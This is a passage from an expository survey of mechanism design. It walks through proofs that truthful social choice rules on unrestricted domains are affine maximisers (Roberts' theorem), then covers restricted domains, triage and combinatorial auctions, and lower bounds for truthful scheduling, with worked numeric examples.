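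For almost every vector of advantages, either $x$ beats $y$ or $y$ beats $x$. Take any vector $\alpha$, and consider reports at which the agents' advantages for $x$ over $y$ are exactly $\alpha$ and every other alternative is worth very little. The rule must choose $x$ or $y$ at these reports, because for each other alternative there are reports at which $x$ is chosen with smaller advantages over it. If the rule chooses $x$, every vector with higher entries than $\alpha$ is in $Q(x,y)$. If it chooses $y$, then $y$ beats $x$ at every vector with lower entries. By monotonicity in differences, $y$ cannot beat $x$ at a vector in $Q(x,y)$.

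With two agents, we can draw this on a plane, with agent 1's advantage for $x$ over $y$ on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis. Alternative $x$ wins in the upper right and $y$ in the lower left, with a thin boundary between them. The boundary never rises from left to right, because extra support from one agent cannot make $x$ need more support from the other. With only two alternatives, nothing else restricts the boundary's shape, so it can be a curve, as it is for the cubic rule.

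### Where the third alternative comes in

Suppose that $x$ beats $y$ with advantages $\alpha$ and $y$ beats $z$ with advantages $\beta$. Then $x$ beats $z$ with advantages $\alpha + \beta$:

$$\alpha \in Q(x,y) \ \text{ and } \ \beta \in Q(y,z) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha + \beta \in Q(x,z).$$

To prove this, take reports at which every agent's advantage for $x$ over $y$ is slightly below $\alpha$, its advantage for $y$ over $z$ is slightly below $\beta$, and every other alternative is worth very little, so the rule must choose $x$, $y$ or $z$. It cannot choose $y$, because $x$ has beaten $y$ with smaller advantages, and it cannot choose $z$, because $y$ has beaten $z$ with smaller advantages. It therefore chooses $x$, whose advantages over $z$ are slightly below $\alpha + \beta$.

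This step rules out the cubic comparison, and the rest of the proof depends on it. It needs a richer domain than the earlier steps, because the domain must allow each agent any advantage for $x$ over $y$ together with any advantage for $y$ over $z$.

The designer may still favour some alternatives with bonuses. To measure this, let $c(x,y)$ be the advantage that $x$ needs to beat $y$ when the advantage is the same for every agent. In the earlier affine maximiser with weights 2 and 1 and a bonus of 4 for $y$, a common advantage $c$ adds $3c$ to the score of $x$ relative to $y$. So $x$ beats $y$ if $c$ is above $4/3$, which gives $c(x,y) = 4/3$. We also have $c(y,z) = -4/3$, because $y$ can beat $z$ even if both agents slightly prefer $z$, and $c(x,z) = 0$.

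In this example, $c(x,y) + c(y,z) = c(x,z)$. The proof shows that this holds for every truthful rule on the unrestricted domain. Since winning advantages add up, $c(x,z) \le c(x,y) + c(y,z)$. Likewise, going from $x$ to $y$ by way of $z$ gives $c(x,y) \le c(x,z) + c(z,y)$. But $c(z,y) = -c(y,z)$, because the region where $z$ beats $y$ ends where the region where $y$ beats $z$ begins. Substituting this into the second inequality gives $c(x,z) \ge c(x,y) + c(y,z)$, so the two sides are equal.

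Because of this consistency, each shift is a difference between two bonuses. For any reference alternative $r$, let the bonus for $x$ be $\gamma(x) = c(r,x)$, the common advantage that $r$ needs to beat $x$. Then $c(x,y) = \gamma(y) - \gamma(x)$ for every pair. In the example, with $z$ as the reference, the bonus for $y$ is $4/3$, which is the original bonus of 4 divided by 3, the sum of the weights.

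Subtracting $c(x,y)$ from every entry of every vector in $Q(x,y)$ removes the effect of the bonuses. The shifted sets still add up, and each contains every vector whose entries all equal the same positive number, however small. They are also the same set, $Q^*$, for every pair. If $\alpha$ is in the shifted set for $x$ and $y$, then so is $\alpha$ with a small enough $\epsilon > 0$ taken off each entry. The vector with every entry equal to $\epsilon$ is in the shifted set for $y$ and $z$, and adding the two vectors shows that $\alpha$ is in the shifted set for $x$ and $z$. Swapping $y$ and $z$ gives the reverse inclusion. A similar argument lets us replace $x$, so we can get from any pair to any other by replacing one alternative at a time.

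Because the set is the same for every pair of alternatives, the trade-off between agents does not depend on which alternatives are being compared. If agent 1's support counts twice as much as agent 2's in choosing between an opera house and a school, it also counts twice as much in choosing between a school and a park.

### The boundary is flat

The next step is to show that $Q^*$ is convex. We already know that the sum of any two vectors in $Q^*$ is in $Q^*$, so it is enough to show that half of any vector in $Q^*$ is also in $Q^*$. The cubic comparison fails this condition too, because $x$ beats $y$ with advantages $(2, -7)$, since $8 - 7 = 1$, but loses with half of those advantages, $(1, -3.5)$.

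Suppose that $\alpha$ is in $Q^*$ but $\alpha/2$ is not. Then $-\beta$ is in $Q^*$ for any vector $\beta$ slightly below $\alpha/2$ in every entry. Since $Q^*$ is closed under addition, $-2\beta$ is also in $Q^*$. But if $\beta$ is close enough to $\alpha/2$, then $2\beta$ is so close to $\alpha$ that it is in $Q^*$ too. $Q^*$ cannot contain both a vector and its negative, so $\alpha/2$ must be in $Q^*$.

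It follows that the midpoint of any two vectors in $Q^*$ is in $Q^*$. Taking midpoints repeatedly shows that $Q^*$ also contains their weighted averages with weights such as one quarter or three eighths. The other weighted averages are in $Q^*$ because each vector in $Q^*$ has a small neighbourhood that is also in $Q^*$.

By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can separate two convex sets that have no point in common. Here the two sets are $Q^*$ and its mirror image, the vectors on the losing side. Together they fill the whole space except for the thin boundary between them, so the flat surface must be that boundary. With two agents it is a straight line through zero. In general there are numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, not all zero, such that

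$$Q^* = \{\alpha : \lambda_1\alpha_1 + \dots + \lambda_n\alpha_n > 0\}.$$

These numbers are the agents' weights. No weight can be negative. If one were, raising that agent's advantage far enough would turn a winning vector into a losing one, but $Q^*$ is closed under increases. We can scale the weights to add up to 1.

Finally, suppose that the rule chooses $x$ at the reports $v$. The agents' advantages for $x$ over any other alternative $y$ are then in $Q(x,y)$ or on its boundary. Undoing the shift gives

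$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,[v_i(x) - v_i(y)] \;\ge\; c(x,y) = \gamma(y) - \gamma(x),$$

which says that the weighted sum for $x$ plus its bonus is at least as large as the weighted sum for $y$ plus its bonus. The rule is therefore an affine maximiser.

### Prices instead of regions

The other proof by Lavi and colleagues builds on the monotonicity conditions of Rochet and of Bikhchandani and colleagues. It proves a weaker theorem because it assumes that every agent is decisive, meaning that each agent can bring about any alternative whatever the others report. This kind of argument is easiest to follow with two agents, by looking at the price list that agent 1 faces.

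With agent 2's report fixed, every alternative has a finite price on agent 1's list, because agent 1 is decisive. Let the surcharge $s_{xy}$ be the price of $x$ minus the price of $y$ on that list. Surcharges satisfy $s_{xz} = s_{xy} + s_{yz}$. On the unrestricted domain, every cycle of alternatives in the graph of payment limits therefore has length exactly zero, whereas cycle monotonicity only requires that no cycle have negative length.

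The surcharge $s_{xy}$ cannot rise when agent 2's advantage for $x$ over $y$ rises. If it did, agent 1's advantage for $x$ over $y$ could rise by less than the surcharge, so that agent 1 took $x$ before and $y$ after. Both agents' advantages would have risen while the choice moved from $x$ to $y$, which monotonicity in differences forbids. Apart from possible jumps, the only part of agent 2's report that affects the surcharge is therefore agent 2's advantage for $x$ over $y$.

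Suppose agent 2's value for $x$ rises by 1 and its other values stay the same. Then $s_{yz}$ doesn't change, so $s_{xy}$ and $s_{xz}$ change by the same amount. Even when agent 2's starting advantage for $x$ over $y$ is fixed, its advantage for $x$ over $z$ can start anywhere, because its advantage for $y$ over $z$ can be any number. A rise of 1 must therefore change $s_{xz}$ by the same amount whatever agent 2's starting advantage for $x$ over $z$. The same is true of a rise of any other size, so the surcharge is a straight-line function of agent 2's advantage, with no jumps. Each extra dollar of agent 2's advantage for an alternative lowers agent 1's surcharge for it by a fixed $k \ge 0$ dollars, where $k$ is agent 2's weight relative to agent 1's.

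The cubic rule would require the following surcharges in the opening example, where agent 2 values $(x, y, z)$ at $(0, 1.1, 2.2)$.

| Agent 1 gets | Instead of | Agent 2's loss | Surcharge under the cubic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $y$ | 1.1 | $\sqrt[3]{1.1} \approx 1.03$ |
| $y$ | $z$ | 1.1 | $\sqrt[3]{1.1} \approx 1.03$ |
| $x$ | $z$ | 2.2 | $\sqrt[3]{2.2} \approx 1.30$ |

On any price list, $x$ would have to cost about 2.06 more than $z$, not 1.30. This version of the proof shows the economic reason for the theorem more clearly than the geometric one does. An agent's surcharges must add up across alternatives, and the others' values must determine them, so the surcharges can only be proportional to those values, apart from fixed amounts.

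Decisiveness excludes some truthful rules, such as dictatorships. In a dictatorship, the other agents cannot change the outcome, so their price lists never contain more than one alternative.

### Ranking columns of values

Mishra and Sen connect the theorem to an older question in welfare economics. A set of reports gives each alternative a column containing one value for each agent. In the opening example, the columns are $(2, 0)$ for $x$, $(1, 1.1)$ for $y$ and $(0, 2.2)$ for $z$. If the rule is neutral, meaning that the names of the alternatives do not matter, choosing an alternative amounts to choosing a column.

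Mishra and Sen rank one column above another if, at some reports that contain both, the rule selects the first but not the second even after allowing for ties. They prove that, for a truthful neutral rule, this ranking has no cycles and does not depend on which other columns are present. A column that is better for everybody ranks higher. Adding the same numbers to two columns does not change their order, just as raising all of an agent's values equally does not change what the agent would buy from a price list. The ranking is also continuous, so it has no sudden reversals.

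Economists had already studied such rankings as a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no satisfactory rule can combine people's rankings of three or more alternatives into one ranking for society. They had found that if a rule can use people's values as well as their rankings, a ranking with these properties must compare weighted sums of those values. Mishra and Sen extend that result to columns limited to an open convex set, which gives the neutral version of Roberts' theorem even if each agent's values are restricted to an open interval, such as between 0 and 1. For unrestricted values, they then derive the general theorem, with bonuses, from the neutral one.

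Dobzinski and Nisan hoped their "modular" proof would help extend the theorem to combinatorial auctions and scheduling, where values are restricted.

### What the proof needs from the domain

Truthful rules satisfy PAD on every domain, but the later steps need a domain where agents can have any differences in value among two or three chosen alternatives while the others are too unattractive to win. The proof never has to control more than three alternatives at once, so it can still work on some restricted domains.

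Carbajal and colleagues give an example with public projects that come in several sizes, where a commuter may care how many lanes a bridge has but not how many seats a stadium has. They assume that every agent is indifferent between at least two alternatives. The proof still works if there are at least five alternatives, because the values of any three can vary freely while two others satisfy the indifference requirement.

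The theorem also extends to infinitely many alternatives, such as every possible level of pollution between zero and some limit. If values must be continuous, a level very close to $y$ must be worth almost as much as $y$, so the proof cannot make every alternative except $x$ and $y$ very unattractive. But it only needs each of them to lose to some other alternative. A valuation with sharp peaks at $x$ and $y$ ensures that levels near $x$ lose to $x$ and levels near $y$ lose to $y$. With this change, the proof shows that every truthful rule that can reach at least three alternatives is an affine maximiser, even if agents can only have smooth valuations.

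Upper and lower limits on values cause more trouble. Mishra and Sen present a rule for two agents with values between 0 and 1, which they credit to Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu. The rule usually subtracts 1.5 from the total for $a$ and chooses whichever of $a$, $b$ and $c$ then has the highest total. But if agent 1 prefers $c$ to $b$ by at least 0.5 and agent 2 prefers $b$ to $c$ by at least 0.5, the rule chooses $c$ even if $b$ has the higher total. For instance, if agent 1 values $b$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 0.7, and agent 2 values $b$ at 0.9 and $c$ at 0.1, the rule chooses $c$ although the totals are 1.0 for $b$ and 0.8 for $c$.

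The boundary between $b$ and $c$ therefore has a bend, yet the rule is truthful. To get $c$ instead of $b$, agent 1 pays the amount by which agent 2 prefers $b$ to $c$, up to 0.5. If agent 1 prefers $c$ by at least 0.5, agent 2 cannot bring about $b$. In the unrestricted case, comparisons with $a$ would force the boundary to be straight. Here $a$ can never win near the bend, because agent 2's value for $b$ is above 0.5 there and the score of $a$ is always below $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The proof needs reports at which all three alternatives are in contention, and there are none near the bend.

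The penalty on $a$ keeps it from being chosen, and a neutral rule cannot have such a penalty. This fits Mishra and Sen's result that neutral truthful rules on such domains maximise a weighted sum of values. They also note that Roberts' theorem holds on any bounded domain when there is only one agent. The prices on the agent's list then do not depend on anyone else's report, so their negatives act as bonuses.

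The proof meets a different obstacle if agents care only about their own share of what the group divides. If two divisions give agent 1 the same share, agent 1's advantage for one over the other is always zero. The winning advantages for this pair therefore all have a zero for agent 1, so they cannot fill one side of a flat boundary. Nath and Sen solve this for divisible goods by working first with divisions that differ in every agent's share. Such divisions come arbitrarily close to every possible division, so continuity extends the result to the rest.

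Their theorem allows any continuous valuation of an agent's own share, including one that falls when the share grows. With three or more agents, it also requires the rule to be non-bossy, which means that an agent cannot change the others' shares without changing its own. Nath and Sen show that without this condition, a truthful rule may not fit the formula. In their example, agent 1 takes its favourite share of a single good, agents 2 and 3 choose from what is left, and nobody pays anything. Agent 3 chooses before agent 2 if agent 1 values its favourite share above some threshold, and after agent 2 otherwise. Agent 1 has no reason to lie because the order does not affect it, and agents 2 and 3 have none because they cannot influence the order. But no fixed weights and bonuses can reproduce the rule, because agent 1's report decides which of the other two takes priority.

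## Truthful rules between one-dimensional and unrestricted preferences

On the unrestricted domain, a designer can choose only a weight for each agent and a bonus for each alternative. When a single number describes each agent, the designer can choose whole functions, such as a price for each agent that depends on the other agent's value. In the earlier service example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, each agent's price is $2V_j - 10$, where $V_j$ is the other agent's value, so both agents get the service at values $(9, 9)$ and neither gets it at $(11, 11)$.

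No affine maximiser can do this. The score of "both get it" minus the score of "neither gets it" is $\lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_2$ plus a constant. It rises when both values rise from 9 to 11, because at least one weight is positive and none is negative. So if "both" has the highest score at $(9, 9)$, it still scores higher than "neither" at $(11, 11)$.

Many formulas besides $2V_j - 10$ also work. The group can serve both agents, one of them or neither, so any price for agent 1 that depends only on agent 2's value can be combined with any price for agent 2 that depends only on agent 1's value. For example, the designer could charge agent 1 the square of agent 2's value and agent 2 a fixed price of 3.

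Some of this freedom disappears when two bidders compete for one item, because their prices must never let both of them buy it. If the seller must also always sell, each price function determines the other. For example, if bidder 1 wins by bidding more than $\sqrt{V_2}$, bidder 2 wins by bidding more than $V_1^2$. Truthfulness allows curved price functions like these, whereas those of an affine maximiser are straight lines wherever they are positive.

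Myerson's revenue-maximising auction uses this freedom. It ranks bidders by an adjusted value, which is the bidder's value $v$ minus the probability of a value above $v$ divided by the density at $v$. Suppose bidder 2's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while bidder 1's is below $v$ with probability $v^2$, so high values are more likely. The adjusted values are then $\tfrac32 v_1 - \tfrac{1}{2v_1}$ and $2v_2 - 1$.

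| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 1's adjusted value | Bidder 2 must bid more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first increase of 0.2 in bidder 1's value raises bidder 2's price by 0.25, and the second raises it by 0.21. The boundary between the two winners is therefore curved, so this auction is not an affine maximiser.

### Restricted domains where the formula survives

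Several theorems recover Roberts' formula on domains smaller than the unrestricted one. They assume either that preferences are varied enough for his proof to work or that the rule meets an extra requirement.

Carbajal and colleagues take the first approach. They require two properties of the domain. The first, elevation of pairs, applies whenever the domain contains valuations $v$ and $w$ such that $w$ favours $x$ over $y$ more strongly than $v$ does. The domain must then contain a third valuation under which $x$ leads every other alternative by more than under $v$, and $y$ leads every other alternative by more than under $w$. This property makes every truthful rule monotone in differences, which the service rule is not. The second property, flexibility, gives the later steps of Roberts' proof the freedom they need to vary two or three alternatives. On a domain with both properties, every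 truthful rule that can reach at least three alternatives is an affine maximiser.

The domain of all continuous valuations has both properties. Suppose a regulator divides pollution permits among firms, and people may care which firms or regions end up with the pollution. If their values can be any continuous function of the whole division, the regulator can choose only weights and a bonus for each division. This would not follow if each firm cared only about its own permits. Carbajal and colleagues say they could not fully assess how much further one can restrict continuous valuations in an economically interesting way.

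Rankings that everyone knows in advance can be enough to break the formula. In one of their examples, two agents choose among $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and neither ever values $w$ more than another alternative. Agent 1 always likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ and $z$, and agent 2 always likes $y$ and $z$ at least as much as $x$. The rule normally picks the highest total among $x$, $y$ and $z$, but it picks $w$ at reports like these:

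| | $w$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2's value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Price to agent 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Price to agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At these prices both agents are indifferent among all four alternatives, so the rule can pick $w$ and remain truthful. An affine maximiser that matched the rest of this rule would need positive weights for both agents. If the leads of 0.5 over $w$ all shrank to 0.4, its score for $w$ would rise relative to every other alternative, and $w$ would still win. But this rule picks $w$ only when all these leads are exactly 0.5. The exception is mild, because it occurs only at exact ties.

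The failure is more serious if values have upper and lower limits, because the earlier rule with a bend in its boundary then departs from the formula over a whole region of reports. Mishra and Sen restore the formula by requiring neutrality. Their proof swaps the values of two alternatives, and the swapped values must also be a possible set of reports, so every alternative must have the same range of values. That condition suits a planner choosing between an opera house and a school, but not an auction, where winning nothing is always worth zero and a pair of shoes is always worth at least as much as one shoe.

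Bidders in an auction also care only about what they win. For divisible goods, Nath and Sen recover the formula by requiring the rule to be non-bossy. The service rule is bossy because agent 1 can report 11 instead of 9 and take the service from agent 2 while keeping its own. If two agents divide everything between them, each share determines the other, so every rule is non-bossy.

Nath and Sen do not know whether their theorem still holds if a larger share is always at least as good, which auction theory usually assumes. Their agents may dislike receiving more, like a firm that must pay to maintain excess bandwidth. For a single indivisible item, non-bossiness is not enough to guarantee the theorem's conclusion. A seller who always sells to one or the other of two bidders satisfies it automatically but can still use curved price functions.

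### Separate decisions, separate weights

A city may have to choose a stadium site, a school's teaching language and a transport system at the same time. Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017), in *Separability and decomposition in mechanism design with transfers*, assume that a resident's value for a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. This rules out many valuations that Roberts' proof uses. For example, if a combination of three parts is worth more than 300 to a resident, at least one part is worth more than 100, and so is every other combination that includes that part.

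Bonuses for combinations can link the decisions, so the planner cannot always treat them separately. Suppose the planner gives a bonus of 1 to a suburban stadium with an English school, 0.95 to a downtown stadium with a French school, and nothing to any other combination. If all values are close to zero, the first combination wins. If one resident's value for the French school then rises to 0.1, the second combination wins with a score of about 1.05, and the stadium moves downtown although only a value for the school has changed.

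Mishra and colleagues remove this link by requiring unanimity, which means that the rule must choose a combination if it is everybody's favourite. When values can be very small, a bonus would sometimes override such an agreement. They prove that, with at least three options for each decision, every truthful and unanimous rule maximises a weighted sum for each decision separately, with weights that can differ between decisions.

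Suppose resident 1 has weight 2 and resident 2 has weight 1 for the stadium, and these weights are reversed for the school. Resident 1 prefers the downtown site by 3 and the French school by 3, and resident 2 opposes each by 4. The weighted sum is $6 - 4 = 2$ for the downtown site and $3 - 8 = -5$ for the French school, so the city builds the stadium downtown and the school teaches in English. The residents' advantages are the same in both decisions, so no rule with a single set of weights and no bonuses would decide them differently. The planner can make this rule truthful by charging each resident the sum of the weighted VCG payments for the two decisions.

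Roberts' proof extends the weights for one pair of alternatives to other pairs by using values at which only two or three alternatives can be chosen. That is impossible here because a resident's values for (downtown, French) and (suburb, English) add up to the same number as the values for the two mixed combinations. If the first two values are high, the mixed ones cannot both be low, so the proof cannot show that the weights for stadiums must equal those for schools.

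### When willingness to pay depends on wealth

Smaller domains allow more truthful rules. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* extends Roberts' formula beyond quasi-linear utility, but only to "parallel" preferences, where the extra amount an agent would pay for $a$ instead of $b$ does not depend on the price of $b$, as long as the agent is no worse off than with its least preferred alternative for free.

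Tideman and Tullock's voter, who chose among options A, B and C, does not have parallel preferences. If B is free, the voter would pay \$32 extra for A. If B costs \$22, the voter is as well off as with C for free, and would pay at most \$50 for A, which is only \$28 more than the price of B.

Suppose agents can have any quasi-linear preferences or just one other preference, this voter's. Then a deterministic truthful mechanism must be a dictatorship in which one agent buys its favourite alternative from a fixed price list, provided that the mechanism can choose any of at least three alternatives, never pays anyone, and never leaves an agent worse off than with its least preferred alternative for free. This result applies only to exact truthfulness. If wealth effects are small, a designer who can tolerate small gains from lying may still be able to use VCG.

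### Auctions that may leave items unsold

Lavi and colleagues obtained the first partial version of Roberts' theorem for combinatorial auctions, in which bidders have values for bundles of different items. They proved that a truthful auction satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives must be "almost" an affine maximiser, meaning that it fits the formula once values are large enough. Under this independence condition, the choice can move from $a$ to $b$ only if some agent's difference in value between $a$ and $b$ has changed. The service rule violates it too, because agent 2 loses the service when agent 1's value rises, although agent 1 values the two outcomes equally and agent 2's values have not changed.

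Nath and Sen show that this condition is stronger than theirs, and an auctioneer has no obvious reason to impose it. However, a truthful auction of several items between two bidders must be an affine maximiser if it always sells every item. Each bidder's bundle then determines the whole allocation, since the other bidder gets the remaining items.

These results suggested that truthful auctions outside the VCG family could not do much better than those in it. But in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2010) found truthful auctions of identical units that are not affine maximisers and can get as close as the designer likes to the highest total value. They called these triage auctions because the prices depend on which of three cases a rival's valuation falls into.

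Suppose Alice and Bob compete for two units. The designer picks a number $\theta$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, here 0.8. If Alice values two units at 10, Bob's prices are as follows.

| Alice's value for one unit | VCG prices for one and two units | Triage prices for one and two units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 10 | 8 and 10 |
| 5 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
| 9 | 1 and 10 | 2.25 and 11.25 |

In the first case, one unit is worth at most 20% of two units to Alice, and Bob can buy one unit for 80% of her value for two. In the middle case, the prices are the VCG prices. In the third case, one unit is worth more than 80% of two units to Alice, and both of Bob's prices rise by the same amount. Alice's prices depend on Bob's report in the same way. The auction is truthful because neither bidder can affect their own prices and each gets the option they like best at those prices.

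The third case keeps the auction from selling more units than exist when it gives the discount in the first case. Suppose Alice values one unit at 1 and two at 10, while Bob values one unit at 8.5 and has no use for a second. Bob buys one unit for 8. At the VCG prices Alice would buy both units for 8.5, so with Bob's the auction would need three units. But Bob's valuation falls into the third case, which raises Alice's price to 2.13 for one unit and 10.63 for two, so she buys nothing and one unit remains unsold.

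The total value is 8.5, whereas VCG would give Alice both units for a total of 10. Dobzinski and Nisan prove that the auction always achieves at least a fraction $\theta$ of the highest possible total, so the loss is small when $\theta$ is close to 1. At $\theta = 1$ the auction is VCG.

This auction cannot be an affine maximiser. Multiplying all values by 1,000 also multiplies all prices by 1,000, so the choice stays the same. Giving Alice the unsold unit would then add 1,000 to the total value, and a larger multiplier would add more, so no fixed bonus for leaving the unit unsold could always outweigh the lost value.

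A seller can guarantee half of the highest possible total value by auctioning the two units as one bundle. Dobzinski and Nisan show that triage auctions are the only truthful, scalable auctions of two units between two bidders that guarantee more than half. An auction is scalable if multiplying all values by the same number also multiplies the prices by that number. Each triage auction is defined by a relative weight for the two bidders and a threshold for each bidder.

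The proof works with prices rather than allocations and uses the guarantee repeatedly. First, suppose that neither bidder has any use for a single unit. The auction must then sell both units to one of them to achieve any positive fraction of the highest total. Scalability makes Bob's price for the pair proportional to Alice's value $v$ for it, so we can write his price as $wv$. Alice's price must then be Bob's value divided by $w$. If it were lower, both bidders would buy the pair at some reports, and if it were higher, neither would at some reports. Later steps extend this reasoning to bidders who also value a single unit.

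Truthful rules have less freedom when there are more units. An auction of $m$ units contains many two-unit auctions, which appear when bidders' values jump at only two quantities, such as 3 and 7 units. The price of a given quantity can be the price of "one unit" in one of these auctions and of "two units" in another. Dobzinski and Nisan use this overlap to show that many of the thresholds equal 1, which is the VCG case. As a result, if a single unit is worthless to both bidders and the second-last unit adds nothing, the auction must maximise a weighted total exactly. They left open whether scalability is necessary. Only the two-unit theorem uses it, so proving that theorem without it would remove the assumption for every number of units.

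### Auctions of different items

No complete characterization of the truthful rules for combinatorial auctions is known yet, and some known rules are far from VCG. One example is the extended parallel second-price auction, which was designed for two bidders who never value a bundle at more than the sum of the values of its parts. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) uses this earlier design. Both bidders report their value for each item on its own. The higher bidder for an item may buy it at the lower bid, and each bidder then chooses their favourite set from the items they may buy.

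| | Item A | Item B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's value | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Bob's value | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Alice may buy A for 4 and B for 3. Her net gain would be 3 from A alone, 2 from B alone and 1 from both, so she buys A. Nobody buys B, although Bob values it at 3. Alice cannot gain by exaggerating, because that would only let her buy an item for more than its value on its own, and an item never adds more than that value to a bundle. As with the triage auction, multiplying all values by the same number does not change the choice, so no affine maximiser matches this rule.

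Rules like this one waste value when items overlap a lot. For two bidders whose extra value from an item never rises as they get more items, Qiu allocates some items at random and sells the rest this way. This randomised auction guarantees about 62% of the highest total value, and is the first truthful auction with practical amounts of communication to guarantee more than half.

With many bidders and arbitrary valuations, the best known deterministic truthful auctions all belong to the VCG family. They choose the allocation with the highest total value from a limited list that the designer fixes in advance. With $m$ items and a practical amount of communication, they guarantee about $\log m / m$ of the highest possible total value, while algorithms that ignore incentives guarantee about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Nobody knows whether a deterministic truthful auction outside the family could close this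 gap.

The auction with the best known guarantee for arbitrary valuations belongs to this restricted VCG family, runs quickly, uses only bidders' values for particular bundles, and makes honesty each bidder's best choice whatever the rivals do. Combining new results with earlier ones, Qiu finds that a truthful auction with a substantially better guarantee would have to lack all four of these properties.

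The last property is stronger than the usual requirement for auctions with several rounds, which is that honesty is best as long as the rivals act in line with some possible valuation. A rival who sees a bidder's first message could reward one message and punish another in a way that no valuation would explain. To make honesty best even then, the auction must either guarantee the bidder a good outcome whatever the rival does next, or make the rival commit before seeing the message. Qiu uses this to show that, with limited communication, such auctions cannot achieve a constant fraction of the highest total as the number of items grows, even for gross substitutes valuations. Under the usual requirement, VCG achieves the highest total for those valuations with the same amount of communication.

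Lower bounds under the usual definition are much weaker. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) proves one by measuring the complexity of the price lists that an auction can present to a bidder. For this proof, it expands the domain to include bidders who want only one particular bundle. According to Qiu, this result and the earlier ones for two bidders separate truthful auctions from ordinary algorithms by only a constant factor, far less than the gap between the best known auctions and the best algorithms.

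## Scheduling: proving what truthful mechanisms cannot do

Researchers have proved much larger losses from truthfulness for scheduling than for auctions. The loss grows in proportion to the number of machines, and researchers know its exact size for deterministic mechanisms.

Nisan and Ronen posed the problem in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001) because they wanted computers with different owners to share work over the internet. There are $n$ machines and a list of tasks. Machine $i$ needs $t_{ij}$ hours for task $j$, and only its owner knows these times. A mechanism assigns every task to a machine and pays the owners, and an owner's utility is the payment minus the hours the machine works. The aim is to minimise the makespan, which is the number of hours the busiest machine works. A mechanism's approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its makespan can exceed the best possible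 one.

VCG instead minimises the total hours worked. It gives each task to the fastest machine and pays the owner the second-lowest reported time. If $n$ tasks each take 1 hour on machine 1 and 1.01 hours on every other machine, VCG gives them all to machine 1, which works $n$ hours, while assigning one task per machine would take 1.01 hours. VCG's makespan is never more than $n$ times the best possible, because VCG's total hours are at most those of the best schedule, and these are at most $n$ times that schedule's makespan.

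Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below $n$. The difficulty is that each owner has a separate private time for every task. If one private speed describes each machine, truthful mechanisms can achieve the smallest makespan. Computing power is not the obstacle, because an algorithm that knew the true times could try every schedule and pick the best one.

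### When a machine must keep its tasks

A machine's times can be any list of non-negative numbers. This domain is convex, so an allocation rule is implementable exactly when it is weakly monotone. The conjecture is therefore a statement about weakly monotone algorithms and does not involve payments.

In the cost version of weak monotonicity, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if machine $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 if not. With primes for the values after machine $i$ alone changes its report, the condition is

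$$\sum_j (a_{ij}' - a_{ij})(t_{ij}' - t_{ij}) \le 0.$$

Almost every lower bound for scheduling relies on the following consequence of weak monotonicity. If a machine's times fall on all the tasks it has and rise on all the tasks it lacks, it gets exactly the same tasks as before.

To prove this, take a task the machine has. The first factor is 0 or −1 and the second is negative, so the product is at least zero. For a task it lacks, the first factor is 0 or 1 and the second is positive, so the product is again at least zero. The sum cannot be positive, so every product is zero. Every time has changed, so every second factor is nonzero and every first factor must be zero.

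The lemma does not constrain a task whose time stays the same, because its product is zero however the task is assigned. It also constrains only the machine whose report changed, so with three or more machines, the tasks not assigned to this machine may move among the others.

### The bound of 2

Take two machines and three tasks, and let every time be 1 hour. Whatever the mechanism does, one machine gets at least two tasks.

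Suppose first that machine 1 gets task 1 and machine 2 gets tasks 2 and 3. If machine 1's time on task 1 falls to 0.01 and its times on tasks 2 and 3 rise to 1.01, then by the lemma machine 1 still gets only task 1, so machine 2 still works 2 hours. But machine 1 could do tasks 1 and 2 in 1.02 hours while machine 2 does task 3 in 1 hour. The ratio is $2/1.02$, or about 1.96.

Now suppose that machine 2 gets all three tasks, and that its time then drops to 0.01 on task 1 and 0.99 on each of the others. It keeps all three and works 1.99 hours. If machine 1 took task 3, both machines would finish in 1 hour, so the ratio is 1.99.

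Smaller changes bring both ratios as close to 2 as we like, so no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2. With more than two machines, the same argument works if the additional machines are very slow.

### Two decades of constants

*Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2020) presents the early bounds in a common scheme. Each machine has a dummy task that it can do in no time and that would take any other machine extremely long. Suppose there are two machines and one real task, which takes either machine 1 hour, and machine 1 gets it. Now suppose machine 1's dummy task takes it 1 hour instead, and the real task takes it 0.99 hours. Machine 1 must still do the dummy task, and by weak monotonicity it keeps the real one, so it works 1.99 hours. If machine 2 did the real task, both would finish in 1 hour.

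Dummy tasks make any imbalance worse. If a better schedule would move work off a machine, and that work amounts to $\beta$ times the better schedule's makespan, adding a dummy task raises the ratio to at least $1 + \beta$.

Koutsoupias and Vidali used this with a long chain of tasks. Machine 1 needs $1/a^k$ hours for task $k$, where $a > 1$. One other machine, different for each task, can also do it but takes $a$ times as long.

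- Suppose machine 1 gets every task. Its total approaches $1/a + 1/a^2 + \dots = 1/(a-1)$ hours as the chain grows, while the other machines could finish everything in 1 hour. With the dummy task, the ratio is $1 + 1/(a-1)$.
- Suppose machine 1 misses some task, and let task $k$ be the first. Lower its times on the tasks it has to nearly zero and raise the others slightly, so that it still misses task $k$. The machine that does task $k$ needs $a$ times as long as machine 1 would, and the later tasks need not take any machine longer than machine 1 needs for task $k$. With the dummy task, the ratio is $1 + a$.

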